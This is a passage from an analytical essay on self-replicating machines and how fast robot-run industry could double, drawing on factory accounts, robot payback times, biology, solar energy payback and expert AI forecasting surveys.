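Cornell's robots can assemble copies of themselves, but people have to make the parts. The RepRap makes some of its own parts, which people then assemble. A robot arm next to the printer might do the assembly, but the pair would then need to make a robot arm too, which would again add to the list of parts it cannot make.

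In 2021, a team that included Josh Bongard and Michael Levin found that swimming clusters they had formed from frog cells could replicate. When the researchers added loose frog stem cells to the dish, the clusters pushed them into piles, and the larger piles developed into new swimming clusters after about five days. Replication usually stopped after one round. The team then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for better body shapes, and C-shaped clusters kept replicating for up to four rounds.

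The frog cells are the most direct evidence that AI can improve a physical replicator, though the algorithm was far less intelligent than a human. They are weak evidence about factories, because the loose cells were already living machines with their own energy supply and molecular equipment, and the clusters only had to push them together.

In 2025 Lipson, now at Columbia University, and his colleagues built robots from magnetic bars. The bars can crawl, join into larger shapes and take in spare bars, and one robot used an extra bar as a walking stick to move downhill faster. The robots grow and repair themselves but do not replicate, and the bars again came ready-made.

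Work on raw materials has proceeded separately. Ellery (2025), in *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon*, reports that a laboratory turned imitation lunar soil into aluminium wire for 3D printing. The process starts by using magnets to concentrate anorthite, the mineral that contains the aluminium. Making wire from soil adds a step that the RepRap and most other prototypes lack, since they start with purchased feedstock. But the laboratory equipment was not made from lunar soil, and nobody has yet shown that the wire could be used to make a complete copy of that equipment.

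### Factories in which robots make robots

With human workers, industry has come closer to closure than the prototypes have. The River Rouge complex near Detroit, which Ford began building in 1918, turned iron ore, coal and rubber into finished cars. Freitas and Merkle say that it made and assembled nearly 100% of the cars' parts. But it did not build a copy of itself, and it needed a very large workforce.

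Robots have been making robots since the early 1980s. Freitas reported in 1981 that the Japanese company FANUC was opening a plant where robots, supervised by about 100 people, would make $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year. The company expected output to reach $300 million in five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce. Freitas thought that people would find more uses for robots as they became cheaper, and that the extra demand would lower prices further.

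In the mid-1970s, Japan's trade ministry sponsored a study of an "unmanned" factory in which ten people would do the work of about 750, making some 2,000 different parts. Its stated goals included self-reproduction. The study led to a seven-year research programme worth about $57 million but not to a factory that copies itself, which is a reason for caution about similar announcements now.

Humanoid robots have revived the idea of self-replicating machines, because they could in principle do the jobs that people still do around factory machines. In March 2025, Figure announced a production line that could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and planned to use its own robots on the line. Tesla said in January 2026 that it would stop making two of its car models and use the space to build its Optimus humanoid, with a long-term target of a million a year. Elon Musk acknowledged at the time that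 Optimus was not yet doing much work in Tesla's factories.

Capacity and targets are weak evidence of closure. Even if humanoids did all the final assembly of other humanoids, they would still resemble NASA's robot that inserts a fuse into a nearly finished copy. The motors, bearings, batteries and chips would come from other factories, and so would the machines that make them. A better measure would be the hours of human work that go into each robot, from mining onwards. Automating final assembly reduces that total only by the hours people spend on final assembly.

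### The dispute over molecular assemblers

Drexler's molecular assemblers would avoid most of these supply chains because they would build everything from small molecules. Freitas and Merkle describe his design for a manipulator arm of about 4 million atoms. If the arm could place a million atoms a second, it would handle its own mass in four seconds. They estimate that a chip-making machine needs 24 days to handle its own mass.

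Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that a molecular assembler was impossible. He reasoned that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them all. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off.

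Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His arm would bring one reactive molecule to a chosen place on a surface, and the surrounding structure would hold the other atoms in position. He also pointed to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that assembles proteins, as proof that molecular machines can build things precisely. In letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that such chemistry cannot make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would work dry, without enzymes, and would position molecules mechanically.

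Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was criticizing a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. But Smalley was right to ask which chemical reactions the machines would use. Drexler had calculations for some of them but very few experiments. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, speeds and error rates such systems would achieve, and it recommended experiments.

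Nobody has built a general assembler, although researchers have moved single atoms with microscope tips and made simple molecular machines. Drexler himself had argued by 2004 that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, because small fixed factories could do the work. Assemblers may still be possible, but a forecast that relies on them assumes chemistry that nobody has demonstrated. Better AI could search candidate reactions much faster, but chemists would still have to test them.

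### What AI would add

None of the main designs relies on a superhuman AI. Freitas said his team concentrated on fully autonomous factories because they were more challenging. He also suggested that people on Earth could operate the machines by remote control or supervise a computer that handled routine work, or that people could live in the factory.

Remote human control could start replication but could not sustain it for long. Suppose each lunar factory needed 100 remote operators, about as many as FANUC planned for its first plant. After ten doublings, 1,024 factories would need about 100,000 operators. After twenty doublings, the factories would need more than 100 million.

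The lunar factory's designers lacked software that could cope with the unexpected. The amount of information involved was a smaller problem. Freitas estimated that the factory would need about 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) to operate and 272 billion (34 gigabytes) to describe itself, which would fit on an ordinary memory card today.

The NASA team's appendix *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* counts 34 subsystems and 111 pipe connections in the acid plant, allots each a small amount of computer memory, and concludes that normal operation needs no expert systems or judgement. It leaves burst pipes, jams, leaks and explosions to mobile repair robots, which would have to diagnose each fault as well as fix it. Experienced technicians do that work in existing factories. Without robots that could do it, the factory would stop whenever something unusual broke and fall behind its doubling schedule.

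AI could help most with this kind of control. It would need to diagnose a damaged machine, plan a repair and carry it out with robot hands. A competent human maintenance crew can do that, so AI and robots at the crew's level might be enough. If so, the control problem might be solved before an intelligence explosion, or early in one. Fast progress in AI research wouldn't guarantee that, because handling equipment takes good robot bodies and practice with physical objects as well as intelligence.

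AI could also contribute to design. Finding and closing every gap in a factory with 100,000 kinds of part would take an enormous amount of engineering, and the NASA group had only one summer. Many AI engineers working in parallel could explore far more designs, and might find machines with fewer kinds of part. That could lower m in Freitas's formula, and a small change in m has a large effect when m is close to one.

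AI could find processes that need less hydrogen or energy, but it would not change the amount of hydrogen in lunar soil or the energy it takes to melt rock. People or robots would still have to build test plants for new processes and run them long enough to find out what breaks. Advanced AI also makes closure harder if it needs modern chips on site, because these are the hardest parts to make. A data link could solve this for factories on Earth, but they would then depend on somebody else's computers.

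The delay since 1980 is not strong evidence that replication has been waiting for AI. A replicating factory on the Moon would have been expensive, and it had no customers. On Earth, companies could hire people to do the work their machines couldn't, and usually had no reason to spend heavily on replacing the last workers or making every part themselves. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats nearly complete closure in materials, energy and information as the most critical requirement, but a business doesn't need that closure if it can buy the parts it doesn't make.

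No one has yet built a system that makes its own parts, as River Rouge did, and also controls itself, as Cornell's robots did. AI would help more directly with controlling existing industry than with providing the materials for a small robot. The most plausible route is therefore to replace the workers in today's mines and factories step by step, rather than to build a compact machine that copies itself from scratch. An intelligence explosion could greatly speed up that replacement, but ordinary progress in AI and robotics could begin it without one.

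## How fast machines could build machines: estimates from industry and biology

If robots gradually took over every job in today's mines, power stations and factories, those sites together would become a self-replicating machine. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how fast such a machine could grow, using factory accounts, robot prices and the breeding rates of animals. Davidson and Hadshar suggest the number of robots might at first double in about a year, and eventually in days or weeks. They call their work a rough research note and have limited confidence in its methods.

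### Why physical growth would start later

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion starts, but not necessarily after it ends. They think AI will take over mental work before physical work, for three reasons. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than the physical economy. Documents, meeting notes and screen recordings already show how people do office work, whereas data on how people handle objects is expensive to collect. Work on a computer also avoids the practical difficulties of the physical world.

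They also expect the industrial explosion to be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to make millions of humanoid robots after perfecting the design. Training an AI system takes months, and building a complex factory usually takes longer.

Their other reason is that AI is improving faster than robots. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. For robots, they estimate a doubling every one to four years. They cite Goldman Sachs, which forecast a 15–20% fall in robot costs over a year and then reported a 40% fall. The estimate for chips falls within the range for robots, so AI's lead depends on combining better chips with better algorithms. Together these double the work a dollar buys every eight months or less,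 which is not much faster than the most optimistic estimate for robots, one year.

The delay in manufacturing is the strongest part of this argument. One reader objected that companies might build the hardware before the AI is ready, as Tesla has done with cars that could become fully autonomous through better software. If millions of capable robots already existed and needed only better software, physical automation could begin almost as soon as the AI arrived. But people buy cars because they can drive them themselves, and few customers would buy humanoid robots that could not yet do useful work.

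### Three stages of growth

In the first stage, AI would direct human workers. They would wear phones or other sensors, and AI would advise them in real time, reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three possible gains. Workers might become twice as productive if they all matched the best, companies might become three times as productive if all were run as well as the best, and the manual workforce might double as office workers lost their jobs to AI. The product is twelve, which they round to about ten.

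These gains partly overlap, since productive staff are one reason well-run companies are productive. Extra workers also need tools. If labour and machinery contribute equally to output, quadrupling effective labour without more machinery only doubles output. If better organisation then triples the result, output rises sixfold instead of twelvefold.

The figure for individual workers comes mainly from two studies, in which workers three standard deviations above average would produce 1.6 and 1.9 times as much as the average worker. A critic pointed out that this calculation assumes that workers' output follows a bell curve, and that the best workers might be much further ahead. Another commentator replied that most studies do find a bell curve, except in elite knowledge work. Another reader doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because most of the world's workers already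 do manual jobs.

Even a tenfold rise in output would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. But it would not require self-replicating machines, and the extra output could help build the first automated factories.

In the second stage, robots would gradually replace the human workers. People would keep the tasks at which they had the greatest advantage until robots could do everything better. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robots and factories to reproduce as a set rather than individually. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, but specialised machines would probably be more efficient later.

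The third stage is nanotechnology. Small machines can work faster relative to their mass because they have more surface through which to take in material. A cube with sides a tenth as long has ten times as much surface area per unit of volume. Several readers thought that a superintelligent AI would skip large robots and go straight to nanotechnology. Another reader suggested engineered organisms that multiply as fast as flies and then merge into larger workers through metamorphosis. Nobody has demonstrated either technology, so ordinary factories are a better basis for estimating how fast growth could start.

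### What factory accounts imply

Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate divides the value of factories' buildings and equipment by the value the factories produce in a year. A billion-dollar factory that produces half a billion dollars of value a year needs two years to produce as much as it cost. For American manufacturing in 2022, they give $2.6 billion of output and $5.4 billion of capital.

Both figures should be in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) puts manufacturing output at $2,684.5 billion, measured as value added, which excludes the cost of purchased materials and services. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which relays official data, puts the capital at $5,464.2 billion. The error does not affect the result because both figures are wrong by the same factor. The official numbers give 2.04 years for 2022 and 2.00 years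 for 2023.

This ratio slightly overstates the doubling time, because new factories could start producing before the two years were over. If all output went continuously into more capital of the same kind, the stock would double in 0.69 × 2.04 years, or about 17 months. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, doubling would take about 21 months.

Davidson and Hadshar adjust the doubling time for several factors. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and labour accounts for roughly half the cost of producing machinery and buildings. But automated factories could run day and night, which they think would outweigh the cost of labour. They also expect better management by AI to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

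Running factories at night would help less than this suggests, because many of the most expensive plants, such as chip factories, steelworks and refineries, already run day and night. The factor of two to four is also weak evidence, since it comes from differences between human workers and between the companies they run.

A more serious problem is that most American factories do not make machines or buildings, and a drug factory, for example, cannot switch to making lathes. According to CEIC, the machinery industry had only $328 billion of capital in 2022, or 6% of the manufacturing total. Manufacturers also reinvest only a small part of what they produce. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2022 ACES Summary* reports that they spent $314.3 billion on structures and equipment that year, about 12% of their value added.

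Manufacturing therefore grows far more slowly than the ratio would allow. Its real value added rose 0.9% between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing*. At that pace, it would double in about 20 years.

Factories also depend on many suppliers whose equipment the calculation leaves out. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Made in America* (2024) found that 80% of the value of American manufacturers' output in 2022 came from domestic content and the rest from abroad. *Total US Manufacturing*, from the American standards agency NIST, reports that manufacturing directly contributed 10.2% of the country's output in 2023, or 17.1% with its purchases from other industries, so suppliers in those industries added almost 70 cents for every dollar of value that manufacturers added. A self-replicating industry would also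 have to copy the suppliers' mines, railways and power stations.

The doubling time depends heavily on how much of this the calculation includes. The table's second row adds a $100,000 robot for each of the 15.6 million people who worked in American manufacturing in 2023. The third row uses the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025), which values private equipment outside housing at $8.6 trillion in 2022, and the bureau's estimate of $20.4 trillion for the matching structures. In that row, manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities must reproduce all $29 trillion with their combined value added of $4.7 trillion.

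| Capital that industry has to reproduce | Capital divided by yearly output | Doubling time with all output reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing capital, 2022 | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| Manufacturing capital and one robot per worker, 2023 | 2.5 years | 1.8 years |
| All private equipment and structures except housing, 2022 | 6.2 years | 4.3 years |

The last row overstates the task because robots would not need copies of shops, hotels and most offices, while the first understates it because factories cannot run without power and materials. The accounts therefore suggest a doubling time of roughly one and a half to four years before any gains from better management. If AI made industry two to four times as productive, the doubling time would fall to between about four months and two years.

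### How soon a robot pays for itself

For their second estimate, Davidson and Hadshar suppose that perfect humanoid robots appear tomorrow at today's prices. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot could do six times as much as one worker, because it would work three times the hours and twice as productively. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. They put current prices at $30,000 to $150,000, which gives a payback time of six weeks to seven and a half months.

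In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar figure. Their robot also costs $100,000, but it works five times the hours of an employee who earns $50,000 a year, so its work is worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity, maintenance and other costs, it pays for itself in a little over five months. They point out that robots could multiply even faster at first if outside investors paid for them. The two calculations only weakly confirm each other, because they assume nearly the same robot price and value of labour.

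Davidson and Hadshar consider a five-month doubling time unrealistic. The price of a robot today includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner can spread that cost over, say, ten years of production. If the number of robots and factories had to double every year, each factory would have only one year to pay for another, so the factory cost included in each robot's price would be ten times as large.

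To calculate this effect, let f be the share of the robot's current price that pays for factory buildings and equipment, and D the doubling time in years. A robot earns 2.4 times its price each year, so its earnings over D years cover the cost of its copy and the copy's share of new factories when 2.4·D = (1 − f) + 10·f/D.

| Share of the price that pays for factories (f) | Doubling time (D) |
|---|---|
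| 0% | 5 months |
| 10% | 10 months |
| 20% | 13 months |
| 50% | 19 months |
| 100% | 24 months |

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the added cost stops mattering at a doubling time of about two years. They make a small error in saying that a robot earns six times as much in two years as in five months, when the correct figure is 4.8 times. Two years is still a cautious estimate, because it matches the extreme case in which the whole price goes toward factories.

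The right value of f is probably higher than a robot company's own accounts would show. The company buys motors, batteries and chips, and their prices include a share of the cost of the suppliers' factories, which the suppliers also spread over many years. If every supplier had to double its factories quickly, those prices would rise too.

Construction speed is another problem, because new factories usually take one or two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks, perhaps fifty times as fast. Allowing for these problems, they estimate a doubling time of one to two years, or about a year or less if AI replaces paid human planning and supervision. They give this method less weight than the one using factory accounts.

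The payback calculation also assumes that robots can keep selling their work at human wages. With many millions of robots, competition would lower the price of manual work, and a robot might take much longer to earn back its cost. That would not by itself stop robots from building more robots, since the amount of work a robot can do doesn't depend on wages. Payback time is therefore a better measure of the first buyers' profit than of the speed of replication.

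### One year or a few years

Davidson and Hadshar give inconsistent estimates of the doubling time. Both of their methods give about a year or less, and in the main text they write that it might be on the order of a year. But at the end of the appendix that contains the estimates, they write that it is likely to be "a few years, rather than months or decades".

The difference matters because a slower start would also delay later acceleration, giving people much more time to respond to an industrial explosion. In the model of accelerating growth in which the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, the stock becomes infinite after 4.3 times the initial doubling time. That is about four years if the initial doubling time is one year, and thirteen if it is three.

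Davidson and Hadshar give several reasons to expect the shorter end of their range. People would still help to build robots, and companies could convert existing factories instead of building new ones. By the time they needed new factories, better robots might have made construction cheaper. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have also doubled in number about every two years.

These products are weaker evidence than they appear, because the rest of industry did not have to double with them. A car company could buy more steel and hire more workers from a much larger economy. The number of robots working in factories has grown more slowly than these products did, and its most recent doubling took six years. But that growth depended on how many robots companies wanted to buy, so it doesn't show how fast industry could make them.

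In a simple example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that an automated factory can build another in two years, and that three quarters of all factories do so while the rest make other goods. The number of factories would then grow by 75% every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. They report that power stations and high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build, not counting permit delays, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months.

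A first doubling time of one to three years seems more reasonable than either five months or a decade. This estimate applies only once robots can do all of the physical work, and it is not a forecast of when that will happen.

### How quickly production could speed up

Experience curves give some idea of how soon machines might become twice as easy to make, which would double their growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before the cost of a product halves. The last column below converts each estimate into the change in cost per doubling of production.

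| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost at each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

From these figures, they conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide its raw data.

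The rows for the whole economy, chips and agriculture count doublings in total research spending, while the others count doublings in production. Davidson and Hadshar justify the comparison by assuming that research on robots would double whenever the number of robots did. That seems plausible if AI does the industry's research, but it means the curve depends on a forecast about research as well as on measured experience.

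Solar panels have one of the best-documented experience curves. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that their price fell more than 200-fold after 1976, while total capacity grew more than 100,000-fold. They also give the usual rule that the price falls by about 20% with each doubling. If that rule held for humanoid robots, and production grew from about 10,000 a year to a billion, as in their illustration, the price of a humanoid would fall by about 97.5%, from $100,000 to roughly $2,500.

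An experience curve for robots can be misleading about the growth of a whole industry. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so the total ever made can double many times within a few years. But companies have made steel, cement and electric motors in enormous quantities for a century or more. Those totals would take far longer to double, so the products' costs would probably fall more slowly.

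Suppose robots account for 20% of the cost of copying the whole industrial system, and buildings and other equipment account for the rest. If robots became ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, the total cost would fall by only 18% and the growth rate would rise by 22%. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other kind of capital might improve more slowly and hold back growth.

The slowest-growing component would also limit the number of working robots. If robot bodies doubled every year but the chips they needed doubled only every three years, after six years there would be 64 times as many bodies but chips for only four times as many. Making more bodies would then be pointless. Companies would move robots to chip production, but that would help only if more workers could build chip factories faster.

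### The most robots the Earth could support

Growth can keep accelerating only if industry has enough energy and space to expand, because an industry that runs out of either after a few doublings cannot learn much from further production. Davidson and Hadshar use sunlight to estimate how far industry could expand. About 2 × 10^17 watts reach the Earth, and a human body uses about 100 watts. If 5% of that sunlight powered robots as efficient as people, it could run 10^14 of them, which is a billion times the number of humanoid robots companies have made so far.

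They then extend the experience curves over this range, starting with a doubling time of one year. In their cautious case, doubling becomes ten times as fast each time production grows 100,000-fold, so the doubling time at the ceiling is about six days. In the middle case, the doubling time falls to about nine hours, and in the fastest case to less than a second.

No robot or factory could double in less than a second, so the fastest case shows that the curves must stop applying at some point. The other two cases are not absurd in this way, but they rely on the same extrapolation over a billionfold increase, without evidence that any large industry could keep learning at a steady rate over that range.

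The ceiling is also questionable. With a hundred trillion robots, each would have about 1.5 square metres of land, before counting the space taken by factories, mines and solar panels. Materials would run short too, at least with today's mining. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total of the world's copper reserves and its known and estimated resources at 6.6 billion tons, or about 66 grams per robot.

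Better mining would help, but copper makes up only about 0.006% of the Earth's crust, so getting a ton of it from ordinary rock would mean processing about 17,000 tons. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that, unless engineers found substitutes, increasing world energy use a hundredfold with solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times those reserves and resources.

In response to worries about raw materials, Davidson and Hadshar say that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have used less of a scarce material, replaced it or found better ways to extract it. A reader countered that people lived close to the limits of their food supply for most of history. The last two centuries support Davidson and Hadshar's claim, but production was not doubling every year in that period. A substitute that took ten years to develop would have arrived in time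 for a slowly growing economy, but an economy that doubled every year would have grown about a thousandfold over those ten years.

### What animals and plants show

Living things are the only machines that copy themselves from simple inputs, and some do it very fast. Davidson and Hadshar chose animals with brains as their comparison because a factory has to respond to its surroundings. At 29 °C, a fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that one pair could become 202 adults in eight days, a doubling time of a little over a day. Rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, can double their numbers in about six weeks.

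*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds simpler examples. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* can double in less than ten minutes.

Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply. One reader objected that evolution rarely finds the best possible design, so a superintelligent AI should be able to design something that multiplies faster than a fruit fly. The objection is reasonable as a claim about physics. Engineers can deliberately accept a short-term loss to build equipment that will speed up reproduction later, which evolution cannot do, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out.

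But the comparison is weaker than either side suggests, because a fly starts with much better materials than a factory does. Fly larvae eat sugars, proteins and other complex chemicals that plants and yeast have already made. In terms of closure, a fly resembles a factory that gets most of its parts from a supplier. The fly's doubling time leaves out the time the plants took to grow, while an industry that started from ore would have to count the time it spent making its materials.

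Duckweed is a fairer comparison, since it grows from sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, but it does not have to mine the minerals, melt metal or make anything except more duckweed. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge the last point, writing that useful replicators would have to make all the machines of a modern economy, and that nobody can program a fruit fly like a computer.

The result also depends on the organism. An estimate based on bacteria gives a doubling time of minutes, and one based on rats gives weeks. People, who are the closest match for a humanoid robot in size and skill, take many years to raise even one child to working age. Fast replication is physically possible for small organisms in good conditions, but we can't infer from this how fast a system that includes steelworks and chip factories could double.

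### The time needed to collect enough energy

A reader also raised the energy payback time of the solar panels that might power a self-replicating factory, a limit that Davidson and Hadshar had left out.

Let P be the power that the panels deliver, and T the energy payback time. If all the energy goes into making more panels, the stock grows as dP/dt = P/T and doubles in T·ln 2, or about 0.69·T. This is less than the payback time because new panels start producing energy before the original ones have generated as much as it took to make them. The payback time for current panels is about a year, though it varies with the type of panel and the amount of sunshine, so the fastest possible doubling time is about eight months.

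A real system would be slower because mines, robots and chip factories also need energy, and panels take time to make and install. The table shows these effects separately.

| Energy payback time | All energy makes panels | Half the energy makes panels | All energy makes panels, with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 1 year | 8 months | 17 months | 12 months |
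| 2 years | 17 months | 33 months | 20 months |

The limit would not apply at the start, because the first robot factories could use power from existing stations. People use energy at about 0.01% of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth, and the energy they use could run 200 billion robots at 100 watts each. Smelters, mines and chip factories would use much more energy than the robots, so the industry would need new power supplies long before it had that many robots.

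Once growth depended on energy from new solar panels, the panels' energy payback time would conflict with the fastest estimates of doubling time. A doubling time of one year is just possible with today's panels if two thirds of their energy goes into making more panels and installation takes almost no time. A doubling time of one week would need a payback time of about ten days, even if all their energy went into making more panels. Cheaper robots or better management could not achieve that without a large change in how companies make panels.

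Another commentator replied that no law of physics fixes the payback time at a year, and that duckweed already doubles in days on sunlight alone. He also expected highly superhuman AI to make fusion power practical. Fusion plants would also have a payback time, since someone has to make their steel, magnets and concrete. It might be shorter than that of solar panels, but nobody can measure it until there is a working plant.

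The duckweed example shows that, within about three days, a solar collector can capture as much energy as was used to make it, but only if it is thin, wet tissue that grows at ordinary temperatures. Silicon panels need purified silicon, glass and metal, which all take a lot of heat to produce. Solar-powered industry could therefore double within a year or two using known technology, but doubling in days would first require inventing a different way to collect energy. If superhuman AI is the fastest way to invent one, an industrial explosion could start at the slower rate without an intelligence explosion, but it probably could not reach doubling in days.

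## What forecasts and scenarios say about the order

Industry could start doubling every year or two without an intelligence explosion, so the order of events depends partly on whether AI learns to do research before robots learn to do physical work. Expert surveys rarely cover the two kinds of work separately. Scenarios do specify which comes first, but they differ on the order.

### Two questions, 56 years apart

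In 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, began surveying researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Some respondents say when they expect "high-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others say when they expect every occupation to be fully automatable. The table shows the year by which each group, taken together, saw a 50% chance of the milestone it was asked about.

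| Year of survey | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the survey edition that AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers answered in December 2024 and that the survey team is not sure why the gap is so large.

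"Every task" already includes laying bricks and repairing pumps, so the gap shouldn't be read as the time robots will need to catch up with AI. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could fill every occupation too. The second date should therefore be no later than the first.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked only when machines could do the work, so deployment does not explain the gap.

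The wording seems to matter more. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the two questions went to different people, so no respondent gave both dates. Before answering, those who got the occupations question considered several particular jobs, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. The survey also asked for dates in two ways. Some respondents named the year by which an event has a 50% chance, and others gave the chance that it happens within a set period, such as 20 years. The second form tends to produce later forecasts, although both ask about the same belief.

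Survey analysts have to turn a few numbers from each respondent into a probability curve and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* A single year such as 2042 also doesn't show how widely respondents disagree.

Part of the gap may still reflect a real belief that the last few jobs will be very hard to automate. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do various shares of all paid human tasks. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. Respondents thus expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as the first 90%. That fits the economists' argument about bottlenecks, but it doesn't show whether the tasks that are hardest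 to automate are physical.

### Which work experts expected machines to learn first

In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, researchers expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027, work in shops by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053. They expected automating their own job, AI research, to take longer than any of these, contrary to the popular view that AI research will be automated before physical work.

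Ten years later, this forecast looks wrong about the direction of progress, though not yet about the dates. AI writes most of the code at one leading AI company, while humanoid robots do little useful work in factories. The researchers may have underestimated how much of their own work consists of writing and testing code. They could still be right about complete automation, since people continue to choose the research goals and check the results.

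More recent surveys do not settle the order either. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition covers only mainly non-physical occupations, yet the date is eight years later than AI Impacts' date for every task, including physical ones. Taken literally, the two dates would mean that machines could do all work before they could do non-physical work, which is impossible. The panels differ, and the institute's standard is demanding (AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile), so subtracting one survey's date from the other's gives no usable estimate of how far robots lag.

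Two questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus come closer to testing the order. The first asks about a "weakly general" AI that has to pass only tests on a computer. The second asks about a general AI that must also, when connected to a suitable robot, assemble a detailed model car from instructions. Forecasters have expected the second system a few years after the first. Robotics accounts for only part of that delay, because the second system must also pass harder tests of conversation and knowledge. A robot that can assemble a model car is also still far from being able to maintain a steelworks.

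### Whether forecasters expect either explosion

Most forecasters who expect very capable AI do not expect an explosion to follow quickly. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence. The median estimate for an explosive improvement in technology worldwide over the same two years was 20%.

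The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predictions, gave 8%. Estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI beats human researchers at month-long projects. So even if AI can do such projects, forecasters mostly expect something else to hold progress back.

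Expectations for the physical economy are lower still. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public how AI would affect growth. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that only the AI specialists expected the American economy to grow by more than 4% a year if AI progressed rapidly. Erdil and Besiroglu set the threshold for explosive growth at 30%. The other groups may be right that factories, permits and habits change slowly. They may also be assuming that AI will affect growth as earlier technologies did. The growth models give reason to doubt this, because AI could replace workers altogether.

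These surveys record opinion at a particular time, and opinion about AI has changed quickly. The answers to AI Impacts' latest survey were more than 18 months old when the results appeared. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers, and about a tenth of them answered. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

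In a newer but much smaller poll in October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would be able to improve itself with little human help. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% thought it already could, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. If researchers disagree about whether AI can already do this, their forecasts of what comes afterward deserve little weight.

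### Superhuman AI first, then robots

AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario with the popular order, in which an intelligence explosion comes before rapid industrial growth. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligent AI by about the end of the year. The physical economy changes only after that, when the US government uses the AI to industrialise rapidly. The AI directs the conversion of existing factories, and robot production reaches about a million a month within roughly a year.

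At a million a month, robots would outnumber the people who work in American manufacturing within a year and a half. For an industrial explosion, rather than constant output, the robots would also have to build more robot factories, as they later do in the scenario.

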